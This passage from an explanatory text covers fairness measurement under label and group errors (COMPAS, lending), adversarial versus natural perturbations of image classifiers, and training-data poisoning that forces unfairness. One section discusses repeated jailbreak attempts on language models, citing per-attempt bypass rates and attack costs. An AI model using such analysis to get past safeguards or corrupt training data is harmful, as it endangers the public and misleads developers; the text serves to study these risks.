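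These calculations cannot establish the true rates, because nobody observed the offences. Researchers who start with correct labels and corrupt them can measure the gap with both sets. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with models that mark out regions of a picture. As label corruption in a set of face images rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who relied on the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

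### A selection error in the same data

The COMPAS data also wrongly include 998 reoffenders, a mistake that went unnoticed for about three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found it by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica had collected records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The journalists correctly dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had.

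| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffence rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The mistake was in effect an artificial prevalence shift. Like the vaccination campaign in the pneumonia example, it changed precision but not the false positive rates. The false negative rates hardly changed either, because COMPAS had rated 62% of the extra reoffenders high risk, close to the 63% for the other reoffenders.

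ProPublica's conclusion therefore stands, but any study that took reoffence rates or precision from the file, including Northpointe's reply, has the same error. After the correction, the groups' reoffence rates still differ by about 13 points, so the scenario with 12% hidden reoffenders remains reasonable to examine.

The error was easy to fix once Barenstein had found it because the full records existed, but often they don't. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment records for the applicants it turned down.

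### From a causal graph to a range of values

Fogliato and colleagues derived their formulas by hand for one kind of error. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated the process so that an analyst can examine other errors, or several at once. They consider proxy labels, selection bias and what they call extra-classificatory policies, which are other decisions by the same organisation that affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, members of that group become less likely to repay, and they then look like riskier borrowers in the bank's records.

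The analyst first draws a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For proxy labels, the graph contains a person's group, their other characteristics, the true outcome, the recorded outcome and the system's decision. The group and the other characteristics can affect everything else, and the true outcome affects the recorded one. Auditors often cannot see the other characteristics, so the method replaces them with an unknown influence on the remaining variables.

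The analyst then chooses a *sensitivity parameter*, δ, which limits the size of the error. Here, δ is the largest share of people whose recorded outcome may differ from the true one.

What remains is an optimization problem. Let q(a, y, r, d) be the unknown share of people who are in group a and have true outcome y, recorded outcome r and decision d. A computer looks for the values of q that make the fairness gap as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

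- For every a, r and d, q(a, 0, r, d) + q(a, 1, r, d) equals the share in the data.
- The q's with y ≠ r add up to at most δ.
- No q is negative.

It then does the same for the smallest possible gap, and the true gap must lie between the two. The analyst can add other assumptions as further conditions. For instance, setting q(a, 0, 1, d) to zero rules out false arrests, and with that condition the program reproduced the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues at every point checked. Other graphs lead to harder problems, but the number of unknowns is finite as long as each variable has only a few possible values. The solver rules out parts of the search space step by step, and its bounds are valid even if it stops early, though they may be wider than necessary.

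Fawkes and colleagues also reviewed standard fairness datasets and judged that every one had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three. (They give the number of datasets as 14, but their appendix table has assessments for only 12.) For example, a diabetes dataset uses hospital readmission as a proxy for illness, and a bank's marketing dataset includes only customers who answered the phone. The review did not measure how large these problems were.

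A fairness result can fail even when the errors in the data are small. One experiment used a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on UCI Adult, the 1994 income data. When up to 5% of the outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing, the upper bound on the fairness gap reached its maximum possible value, so the data could no longer rule out any degree of unfairness.

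High-earning women are only a few per cent of the people in UCI Adult, so wrong records for 5% of people could outnumber them. An error rate of 5% is also plausible. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had errors in matching people to their criminal records.

### Why some measures are more fragile

Take the hospital from the pneumonia example, whose classifier refers 240 of 300 sick patients and 70 of 700 healthy ones. If up to 20 of the 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, in either direction, the true rates could lie anywhere in these ranges:

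| Measure | From the records | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 31% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 7% to 13% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 75% to 86% |
| Precision | 77% | 71% to 84% |

Wrong diagnoses cannot change the acceptance rate, because it is calculated without them. Precision can change the most here because the 20 errors could all fall among the 310 referred patients, where each one changes precision by about a third of a percentage point. The same errors change a false positive rate less, because it is calculated over about 700 people. When two groups are compared, errors can raise the metric for one group and lower it for the other, so the possible error in the gap is about twice as large as for a single group.

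Fawkes and colleagues found the same order on real datasets. They trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, using three types of model and six fairness criteria, and averaged the worst-case gaps. Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. Equalized odds was less robust than either of the error rates it combines, because the researchers scored it by the larger of the two gaps.

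This order does not hold for every dataset. On the German credit, law school and student datasets, among others, the most fragile measures tended to be the false negative rate and the precision of *negative* decisions. Missing data can also affect demographic parity. If 5% of the hospital's patients are missing from the data, its true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 29% to 34%.

Demographic parity is robust to errors in recorded outcomes because it ignores outcomes, which is also why Hardt and colleagues object to it. Choosing it for this robustness alone would be a mistake, because an auditor who cares about wrongful refusals still needs to know who was wrongly refused.

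### Wrong or inferred group membership

Measuring any fairness gap also requires knowing who belongs to which group. People may decline to state their group or state it falsely, and some organisations are not allowed to ask.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple bound on how far errors in recorded group membership can undermine a fairness result. Suppose a classifier satisfies a criterion such as equal opportunity for the recorded groups, and the recording errors leave the size of each group unchanged. Then the violation for each true group is at most the share of its members recorded in another group. If 10% of a group's members are mislabelled, its true positive rate could fall up to 10 percentage points further below the overall rate than the criterion allows.

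In experiments, they randomly changed the group labels of 10% to 50% of people in UCI Adult and in a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. Ordinary fairness training still met the criterion for the recorded groups, but it violated the criterion for the true groups by more as the errors increased, probably because the errors shrank the recorded gaps and left the training with less to correct. Two methods that guard against the worst case met the criterion for the true groups on average, but made more wrong predictions.

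Random errors tend to hide a gap between groups, but errors in inferred group membership can exaggerate it. American lenders generally may not ask car loan or credit card applicants about their race. Regulators have therefore inferred it from surname and address, and they used this kind of inference to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why critics found that the method overstated disparities.

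In their example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B live in two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from A and 30 from B, and the lender approves everyone there. The poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender refuses them all. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood will calculate rates of 100% and 0%. The auditor's errors are correlated with the lender's decisions, since the auditor misclassifies exactly those people from group B who got loans.

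Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally, so that a resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in this example because the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender favours group A within each neighbourhood, fractional counting underestimates the gap.

They tried both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications in which people had stated their race, inferring race from location alone. Assigning people to their most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and fractional counting understated them. The true gap does not always lie between the two estimates. In another of their examples, a lender favours group B within each neighbourhood and the true gap is 10 points, but assigning people to the majority group gives 46 points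 and fractional counting gives 18.

The overestimate grew when the researchers raised the probability required to assign an applicant to a group from 50% to 90%. The share of applicants they could not classify also rose, from 6.5% to 63%.

Missing labels can also conceal harm to a smaller group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a model may look acceptable for every group an audit covers while harming a subgroup, such as women of one race. It removes race and sex labels from complete data, measures how the results change, and compares that change with the variation between two ordinary training runs. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell harm to a subgroup from noise. Some newer audit methods still require known groups. For example, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether gaps in the COMPAS data exceed a limit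 fixed in advance, but leaves missing group labels to future work.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic for estimating a rate. The recorded AUROC of COMPAS for white defendants is about 0.69. With 12% hidden reoffenders (people who reoffended but were not rearrested), the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. It would be 0.51 only if the hidden reoffenders were all the lowest-scoring people without a new arrest, and 0.84 only if they were all the highest-scoring. Fogliato and colleagues simulated several ways in which the chance of arrest might depend on a person's risk, and the hidden reoffenders were always spread across both ratings. They acknowledge that the worst-case bounds are likely to be too conservative. Such bounds suit deliberate corruption better, because someone who chooses the errors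 can aim for the extremes.

Even a wide range can settle a question. A range of 4% to 29% is a poor estimate of the white false positive rate, but it is enough to show that the rate is below 45%, which was the point in dispute. The width matters only when some values in the range support the conclusion and others contradict it, as with precision.

An analyst can then narrow the range by assuming more. Fawkes and colleagues removed one arrow from the COMPAS graph, so that a reoffender's chance of escaping arrest depended on their group but not on their other characteristics. Under this assumption, the true false negative rate equals the recorded one, 48%, however many reoffenders are hidden. With up to 12% hidden, the false positive rate lies between 16% and 23%, compared with between 4% and 29% without it.

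This precision comes entirely from the assumption, which there is good reason to doubt. If police watch people with long criminal records more closely, those who escape arrest will tend to have short records and low scores, and the actual false negative rate will be above 48%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

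Estimating the number of hidden reoffenders from the data is difficult for the same reason. Fogliato and colleagues tried two established methods, both of which assume that all reoffenders in a group are equally likely to escape arrest. For white defendants, one method estimated the share who escaped at 12% to 18%, depending on the model, and the other at 54% or 55%. The methods differ mainly in how predictable they assume reoffending is, and we cannot determine from arrest records which assumption is right.

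Outside information is a better way to narrow the range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers auditors who must combine incomplete datasets because no single one has all the variables they need. In its experiments, the range of possible fairness values always contained the true one, but many of the combinations that produced the range were unrealistic, and further external data could exclude them. For COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues suggest studies in which people report their own offences, which could indicate how many reoffenders escape arrest and whether most of them would get low scores.

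## How does a change chosen by an adversary differ from a natural one?

Worst-case bounds like those for COMPAS are best suited to errors chosen by an *adversary*, someone who wants to cause a failure. Some adversaries poison the training data, while others alter the inputs to a trained system. The difference between a chosen input change and an accidental one has a simple mathematical form.

### An average or a maximum

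Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and let δ be a change to it, such as noise in its pixels. Assume that the change is too slight to alter the correct answer. To describe natural change, researchers specify how likely each δ is and calculate an average:

natural error rate = average over x and δ of error(x + δ)

Here error(x + δ) is 1 if the system gets the changed input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. To describe adversarial change, they specify only which changes the adversary may make, usually all those up to a certain length, and take the maximum:

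adversarial error rate = average over x of the maximum over permitted δ of error(x + δ)

Suppose each X-ray can change in 1,000 equally likely ways, and exactly one of them causes a mistake. The error rate is then 0.1% when the change occurs naturally and 100% when an adversary chooses it.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness to random corruption and to adversaries using the *error set*, the set of inputs the system gets wrong. Robustness to random corruption is the probability that a corrupted input falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies further than some distance ε from the error set. The first depends on how much of the space around an input the error set fills, and the second depends only on how close the error set comes to the input. An error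 set can come very close to an image while filling almost none of the space around it, because that space has so many dimensions.

### Why random noise does less damage

A linear classifier shows the effect most clearly. It multiplies each pixel value in an image x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The classifier's decision depends on whether the score is above or below zero.

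A change δ moves the score by w·δ. The adversary gets the most movement for a given length by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. The shortest change that flips the decision therefore has length

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is also the distance from the image to the *decision boundary*, the surface on which the score is zero.

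Now take a random direction v of length 1. A step of length t along v moves the score by t(w·v), so the decision flips when t reaches |f(x)| / |w·v|. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so the square of v's component along w averages 1/d. That component is therefore typically about 1/√d, which makes |w·v| about ‖w‖/√d and gives

t ≈ √d × r

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, whose square root is 388. To cause an error, random noise must be several hundred times as long as a perturbation chosen by an adversary.

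Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this with explicit constants in *Robustness of classifiers*. They also showed that if the adversary can choose the change only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops from √d to about √(d/m). Someone who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as someone who controls them all, so mostly random noise with a small adversarial component is much closer in effect to an attack than to purely random noise.

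Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, but the result still holds, with slightly looser constants, if the boundary bends gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For an adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least roughly 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They could not measure the radius reliably in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of real networks, which looked almost flat except where the regions of several classes met.

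They also tested the prediction on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the decision, first without restriction and then within random subspaces, and compared the ratio of the two lengths with the predicted √(d/m). On average, the measured ratio was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. The smallest subspace tested had 1% of the dimensions, so the test did not come close to purely random noise.

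The factor of √d also depends on noise spreading evenly over all directions, and natural changes often don't. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) worked out the factor for noise in which pixels vary together. For most linear classifiers the factor is still around √d, but it shrinks as more of the noise falls along w. If all the noise falls along w, the factor is 1, up to a constant, and a natural change can do as much damage as an attack of the same length. A new scanner that brightens or blurs the whole image changes many pixels together, so its effect could be far worse than that of random speckle.

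Ford and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 57% of photographs with severe random noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% when they used JPEG copies of the same noisy photographs, although people can hardly see the difference. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and nobody had designed it to fool the network.

### From an error rate to the nearest error

The argument also works in reverse: a classifier's error rate in random noise reveals how close its nearest error is. Let the noise at each pixel follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, only the component of the noise along w matters, and it has standard deviation σ too. An error occurs when this component carries the image across the boundary at distance r. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and

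r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The noise typically has length σ√d, which is about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little:

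| Error rate in noise of 0.1 per pixel | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Even if noise causes only one error in a billion, a rate too low for any ordinary test to measure, the nearest error is still about 65 times closer to the original input than a typical noisy version is.

With a curved boundary, this formula need not hold for the clean image. What holds for an error set of any shape is a theorem about the noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, and μ is below one half, then

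median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. If μ is at least one half, the median distance is zero. For any classifier, if σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

The theorem applies only to noisy copies, so the clean image can be much farther from an error. For example, a classifier that misclassifies only images more than 38.96 away from the clean one is mathematically possible. Almost all the noise has a length close to 38.8, and about 1% of it is long enough to cause an error. A typical noisy copy is then less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is almost 39 away from one.

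Real networks don't seem to behave this way. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1%, then searched for the nearest error with a standard attack program. On most images, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary. One exception was a handwritten-digit network that withstood small perturbations better after special training but did no better in noise. The searches can also miss errors. For one photograph of a panda, the flat-boundary formula predicted that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle would be 0.246 away. A search aimed at that class found one at 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong answer found an error at 0.024.

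Ford and colleagues conclude that the small perturbations that fool image classifiers, known as *adversarial examples*, are to be expected given how often the same classifiers fail in random noise. Developers can therefore check a defence against adversarial examples by testing whether it also improves accuracy in random noise. Several published defences had appeared to work because they stopped attack programs from finding errors that were still there. None of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in random noise, so this check could have alerted their developers to the problem.

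### Synthetic changes and natural ones

Noise and attacks are both *synthetic* changes, which researchers make by modifying existing images. A natural change, such as the arrival of next year's patients, brings new images instead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that withstand synthetic changes also do better under natural ones.

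Researchers tested 204 models under 213 conditions. All the models classified photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The synthetic conditions included blur, simulated fog, altered artistic style and adversarial attacks. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on the old and new sets, so the new photographs are not inherently harder to recognise.

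A comparison of raw accuracy would have been misleading, because models that do better on the original test usually do better on the new one too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to 78 standard models to predict accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy predicted from the original test

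A technique can raise this figure while making a model worse overall, if it lowers accuracy more on the original test than after the shift. The paper therefore also calculates *relative robustness*, which is how much the technique changes a given model's accuracy after the shift. A useful technique should improve both measures.

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions. The correlation with robustness to attacks was −0.05, so a model's resistance to attacks did not help predict how well it would handle new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and not reliably.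 One of the best such models lost 7.5 percentage points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. Another was trained on 300 times as many images as the standard models and did slightly worse than predicted.

Two of the natural shifts used video. For each clip, the researchers scored a model on whichever of several neighbouring frames it handled worst, so these tests measure the worst case among a small set of natural changes. Training against attacks raised effective robustness on these tests, by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. Such training seems to help when the natural test resembles an attack. But it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, among models of one common design, accuracy on the worst frames fell by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

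Another dataset, ImageNet-A, contained only photographs that one network had misclassified. Weaker models scored close to chance on it, but stronger ones gained at least eight points on it for every point they gained on the original test. Images chosen to defeat one system may therefore not be hard for later ones, and a good score on an old collection of attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand new ones.

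These results do not contradict Ford and colleagues, who linked random noise to small perturbations of the same image. A new photograph of a different dog is not a small perturbation of anything in the test set. The results also leave open the possibility that synthetic tests sometimes help. In a supplementary test on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one model trained against attacks gained 22.7 points in effective robustness and 5.7 in relative robustness. Taori and colleagues studied a single task and did not examine shifts between demographic groups, so their results bear only indirectly on fairness.

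CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from images paired with text, much as CheXzero learned from X-rays and their reports. It can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet. Used this way, it reduced the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models had the best effective robustness on all seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues used, but were no more robust than standard models to synthetic corruptions, so robustness to either kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the other.

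The gain in robustness seems to come from the variety of the training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) finds that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out size as the explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs lack the advantage, and that further training on ImageNet reduces it in models that have it. A hospital that adapts a broadly trained model to its own images might likewise make it less robust.

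There are two reasons for caution. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check how many of the test images were in it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models that perform well on familiar kinds of images can still do much worse on medical images, charts or documents.

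### Repeated attempts

An adversary can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in a thousand attempts sounds safe, but persistence changes the figure:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure when p = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
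| 5,000 | 99% |

To keep the chance over 1,000 attempts below 1%, p would have to be about one in 100,000. A developer would need about 300,000 random tests without a failure to show this at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ordinary users also make many attempts between them, so a widely used system with a 0.1% failure rate will fail often. Failures under attack differ in the harm they cause. If a thousand people each ask a chatbot for medical advice and one gets a dangerous answer, the other 999 still get good ones. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success, so 999 earlier refusals don't prevent the harm.

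The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which an average failure rate does not guarantee. If a safeguard always fails for one harmful request in a thousand and never fails for the others, its average failure rate is 0.1%, but a person who wants an answer to one particular request gains nothing by repeating it. On the other hand, attackers can learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Readers cannot tell from an average rate alone which of these situations applies.

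Published success rates for attacks on current language models are well above 0.1% on some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers have made safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

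### Which evidence supports which claim

The evidence a developer needs depends on who or what will choose the inputs.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The system will be as accurate for next year's patients | Average error in a fresh sample of those patients |
| The system tolerates a noisy scanner | Average error on images with that scanner's noise |
| No change smaller than ε alters a correct decision | A mathematical proof; a search for counterexamples can only refute the claim |
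| A determined attacker is unlikely to succeed | Success rates of skilled attackers as they spend more time and money |

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. An average cannot support a claim about attackers, because attackers look for the rare failures that barely affect the average.

A system that withstands the worst change in a permitted set will withstand every other change in that set, but it may still fail on changes outside it. A proof that no perturbation of length 0.23 can fool a classifier does not show how the classifier will perform in fog, which changes the image by far more than that. In one of Ford and colleagues' tests, a network trained to withstand small attacks was only 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinarily trained network. A hospital whose new scanner altered contrast would have been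 better off with the ordinary network.

For claims about attackers, the cost of a successful attack can be more informative than a failure rate, because it can be compared with what a likely attacker could afford. The research organisation FAR.AI used this measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two of the four leading language models it tested withstood its attacks, and the other two each failed for less than $300.

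## How much can a little deliberately corrupted training data do?

An adversary who can alter a system's training data can create new errors, instead of having to find inputs that trigger existing ones. How much corrupted data they need depends on whether they want to make a classifier unfair, make a model worse in general, or plant a hidden behaviour in a language model.

### Malicious noise

Konstantinov and Lampert study fairness under *malicious noise*, a model of corruption that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. It has four steps:

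1. A clean dataset is a random sample from the true population.
2. Chance marks each record with probability α, independently of the others.
3. The adversary replaces the marked records with anything they like, including false labels and false group membership.
4. The developer receives the dataset without the marks, and uses it to choose a classifier from a fixed list.

The adversary knows the population, the clean records and the developer's training method, but cannot choose which records to replace. Some other models also let the adversary choose those records, and such stronger adversaries can do anything this one can. The developer may use any training method and any amount of data. The theorems compare the classifier the developer chooses with the best one on the list, based on how both perform on the true population.

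### Two worlds that look the same

The main proof describes two possible worlds that need different classifiers, and shows that the adversary can make their data identical. Suppose a lender has 100,000 records, 10,000 of them from a smaller group, and the adversary controls 1%. The table shows the average number of records for each of the four kinds of loan application.

| Kind | First world | Second world | After corruption, in either world |
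|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89,495 from the larger group, who repay | The same | 88,600 |
| 2 | 9,495 from the smaller group, who default | The same | 9,400 |
| 3 | 505 from the smaller group, who repay | 505 from the larger group, who default | 500 of each |
| 4 | 505 from the larger group, who default | 505 from the smaller group, who repay | 500 of each |

The lender must choose between two rules. Both accept kind 1 and reject kind 2. Rule A also accepts kind 3, while rule B accepts kind 4 instead.

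In the first world, rule A makes no mistakes. It accepts 99.4% of the larger group and 5.1% of the smaller one, a demographic parity gap of 94.4 points. Rule B gets 1% of cases wrong. It accepts everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one, a gap of 100 points. In the second world, the two rules' results are swapped. The lender sees the same data in both worlds, so any method of choosing between the rules will pick the wrong one at least half the time in at least one world. Collecting a million more records from the same source would only confirm that kinds 3 and 4 are evenly split.

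In general, if P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' shares of the population, the adversary can force both of the following with probability at least one half:

extra gap in demographic parity ≥ min{α / (2 × P₀ × P₁ × (1 − α)), 1}

extra error rate ≥ min{α / (1 − α), 2 × P₀ × P₁}

With 1% of the data corrupted, the results are:

| Smaller group's share of the population | Extra gap | Extra error rate |
|---|---|---|
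| 50% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 2% | 25.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.5% | 100 points | 1.0 point |

As the smaller group shrinks, the loss of accuracy stays the same, but the loss of fairness grows roughly in inverse proportion to the group's size. The loss of fairness depends on the number of corrupted records relative to the number of records from the smaller group. If the lender doubled its dataset by adding 100,000 clean records from the larger group, the corrupted share would halve to 0.5%, but the smaller group's share would also halve, to 5%, so the forced gap would fall only slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.3.

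Data from a more reliable source would help much more. Every genuine application of kind 3 comes from the smaller group in the first world and from the larger group in the second, so the lender could identify which world it is in from a single verified record of kind 3 or 4. Those kinds make up about 1% of applications, so 300 randomly chosen and verified records would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier research in which even a small trusted dataset greatly improved models trained on corrupted data.

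The theorem establishes that for any training method there is some problem on which the adversary wins, not that the adversary wins on every dataset. The problem used in the proof is artificial. If the list included a rule that rejects everyone, the lender could choose it and have no gap, though the rule would be useless. The gaps in the table are added to whatever gap the best classifier already has, which is very large in the lending example.

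Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result for equal opportunity that avoids this last weakness, because the best classifier in their proof makes no errors and is perfectly fair. For small α, corruption can force a gap in true positive rates of α / (2 × (1 − α) × P₁₀), where P₁₀ is the share of the population who belong to the smaller group and qualify. At the hospital from the pneumonia example, a group with a tenth of the patients and a prevalence of 30% would have a P₁₀ of 3%, so corrupting 1% of the records could force a gap of 17 percentage points.

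### Unfair but accurate

In these examples the wrong classifier also makes more errors, so checking accuracy on clean data might expose it. Theorem 3 in the same paper covers a case where this check fails. Suppose everyone who submits an application of kind 3 or 4 repays. In the first world, kind 3 applicants belong to the smaller group and kind 4 applicants to the larger one. In the second world, the groups are swapped. Rules A and B now each turn away 505 people who would have repaid, so they are equally accurate in both worlds. Their gaps still differ by 5.6 points, and the adversary can still hide which rule is fairer by falsifying group membership.

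The developer can therefore end up with a classifier that is as accurate as any on the list but less fair than it needs to be. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this more worrying than a loss of accuracy, because an organisation that does not record people's groups when using the system might not notice the unfairness for a long time.

This example depends heavily on the lender having only a few rules to choose from. A third rule that accepted both kinds 3 and 4 would make no errors, and its gap would be within a point of the best one. The corrupted data would also favour this rule, because everyone of kinds 3 and 4 repays in them.

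The paper also proves upper limits on the damage. A developer can choose the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of its error rate and its fairness gap on the corrupted data. With enough data, the extra gap is at most of the order of α/P₀, for any population and any adversary. The lower bound depends on α and P₀ in the same way, but the constants are far apart, so the theory predicts how the damage grows much better than how large it will be. For 1% corruption and a group of 10%, the adversary can force an extra gap of 5.6 points, while the guarantee allows up to 92 points even if the developer puts almost all the weight on fairness.

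### A reply: randomised decisions

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the developer use classifiers outside the original list, made by taking any classifier on the list and overriding it at random in some share of cases. The overriding may differ by group.

For demographic parity this works well. If a group makes up a share r of the population, the adversary can change its recorded acceptance rate by at most

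α / ((1 − α) × r + α)

With 1% corruption, the change is 9 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 34 points for one that makes up 2%. The developer can cancel the change by accepting or rejecting some members of the group at random. This affects about 0.9% of all decisions for the larger group and about 0.7% for the smaller one. The two shares are close because the smaller group needs a larger correction but has fewer members. Over both groups, the extra error rate is at most 2α/(1 − α), or about 2%. Even without a fairness requirement, the adversary could force an extra error rate of about 1%.

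Other fairness measures are more expensive to satisfy:

| Requirement | Extra error rate an adversary can force |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Calibration, if the developer can redraw the score bands afterwards | At most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | Large however small α is |
| Predictive parity | Large however small α is |

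The proof for equal opportunity uses an example in which the smaller group makes up √α of the population, or 10% when α is 1%. Half of each group qualifies, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds records to the smaller group that are labelled as qualified but otherwise look exactly like those of unqualified people. These make up 17% of the group's recorded qualified members, so the perfect classifier now seems to have a true positive rate of 83% in the smaller group and 100% in the larger one. To make the rates equal, the developer can either accept the smaller group's unqualified members, who are 5% of the population, or reject 17% of the larger group's qualified members, which is nearly 8% of the population. Either way, corrupting 1% of the data causes errors for at least 5% of people.

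Equalized odds can fail completely if the smaller group's share of the data is no more than α, because the adversary then controls enough records to contradict every genuine record of who in that group qualifies. Any classifier must then accept the group's qualified and unqualified members at the same rate, and equalized odds extends that requirement to the larger group. If half of the larger group qualifies, half of the decisions about that group will be wrong.

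Noise can have this effect without being malicious. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) compares noise spread evenly over two groups with noise concentrated in one, at the same average error rate. Under equalized odds, the concentrated noise leaves only decision rules that ignore the data entirely. Judging a fairness claim therefore requires knowing which groups the wrong labels fall in, as well as how many labels are wrong.

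Two points limit how far the reply overturns the earlier result. First, Blum and colleagues describe the earlier theorems as forcing a large loss of accuracy, but the forced loss in those theorems is only about α, while the fairness gap can be large. Second, the reply assumes that some classifier on the original list is perfectly fair. This holds for the earlier paper's equal opportunity example but not for the lending example, where the fairer rule has a gap of 94 points.

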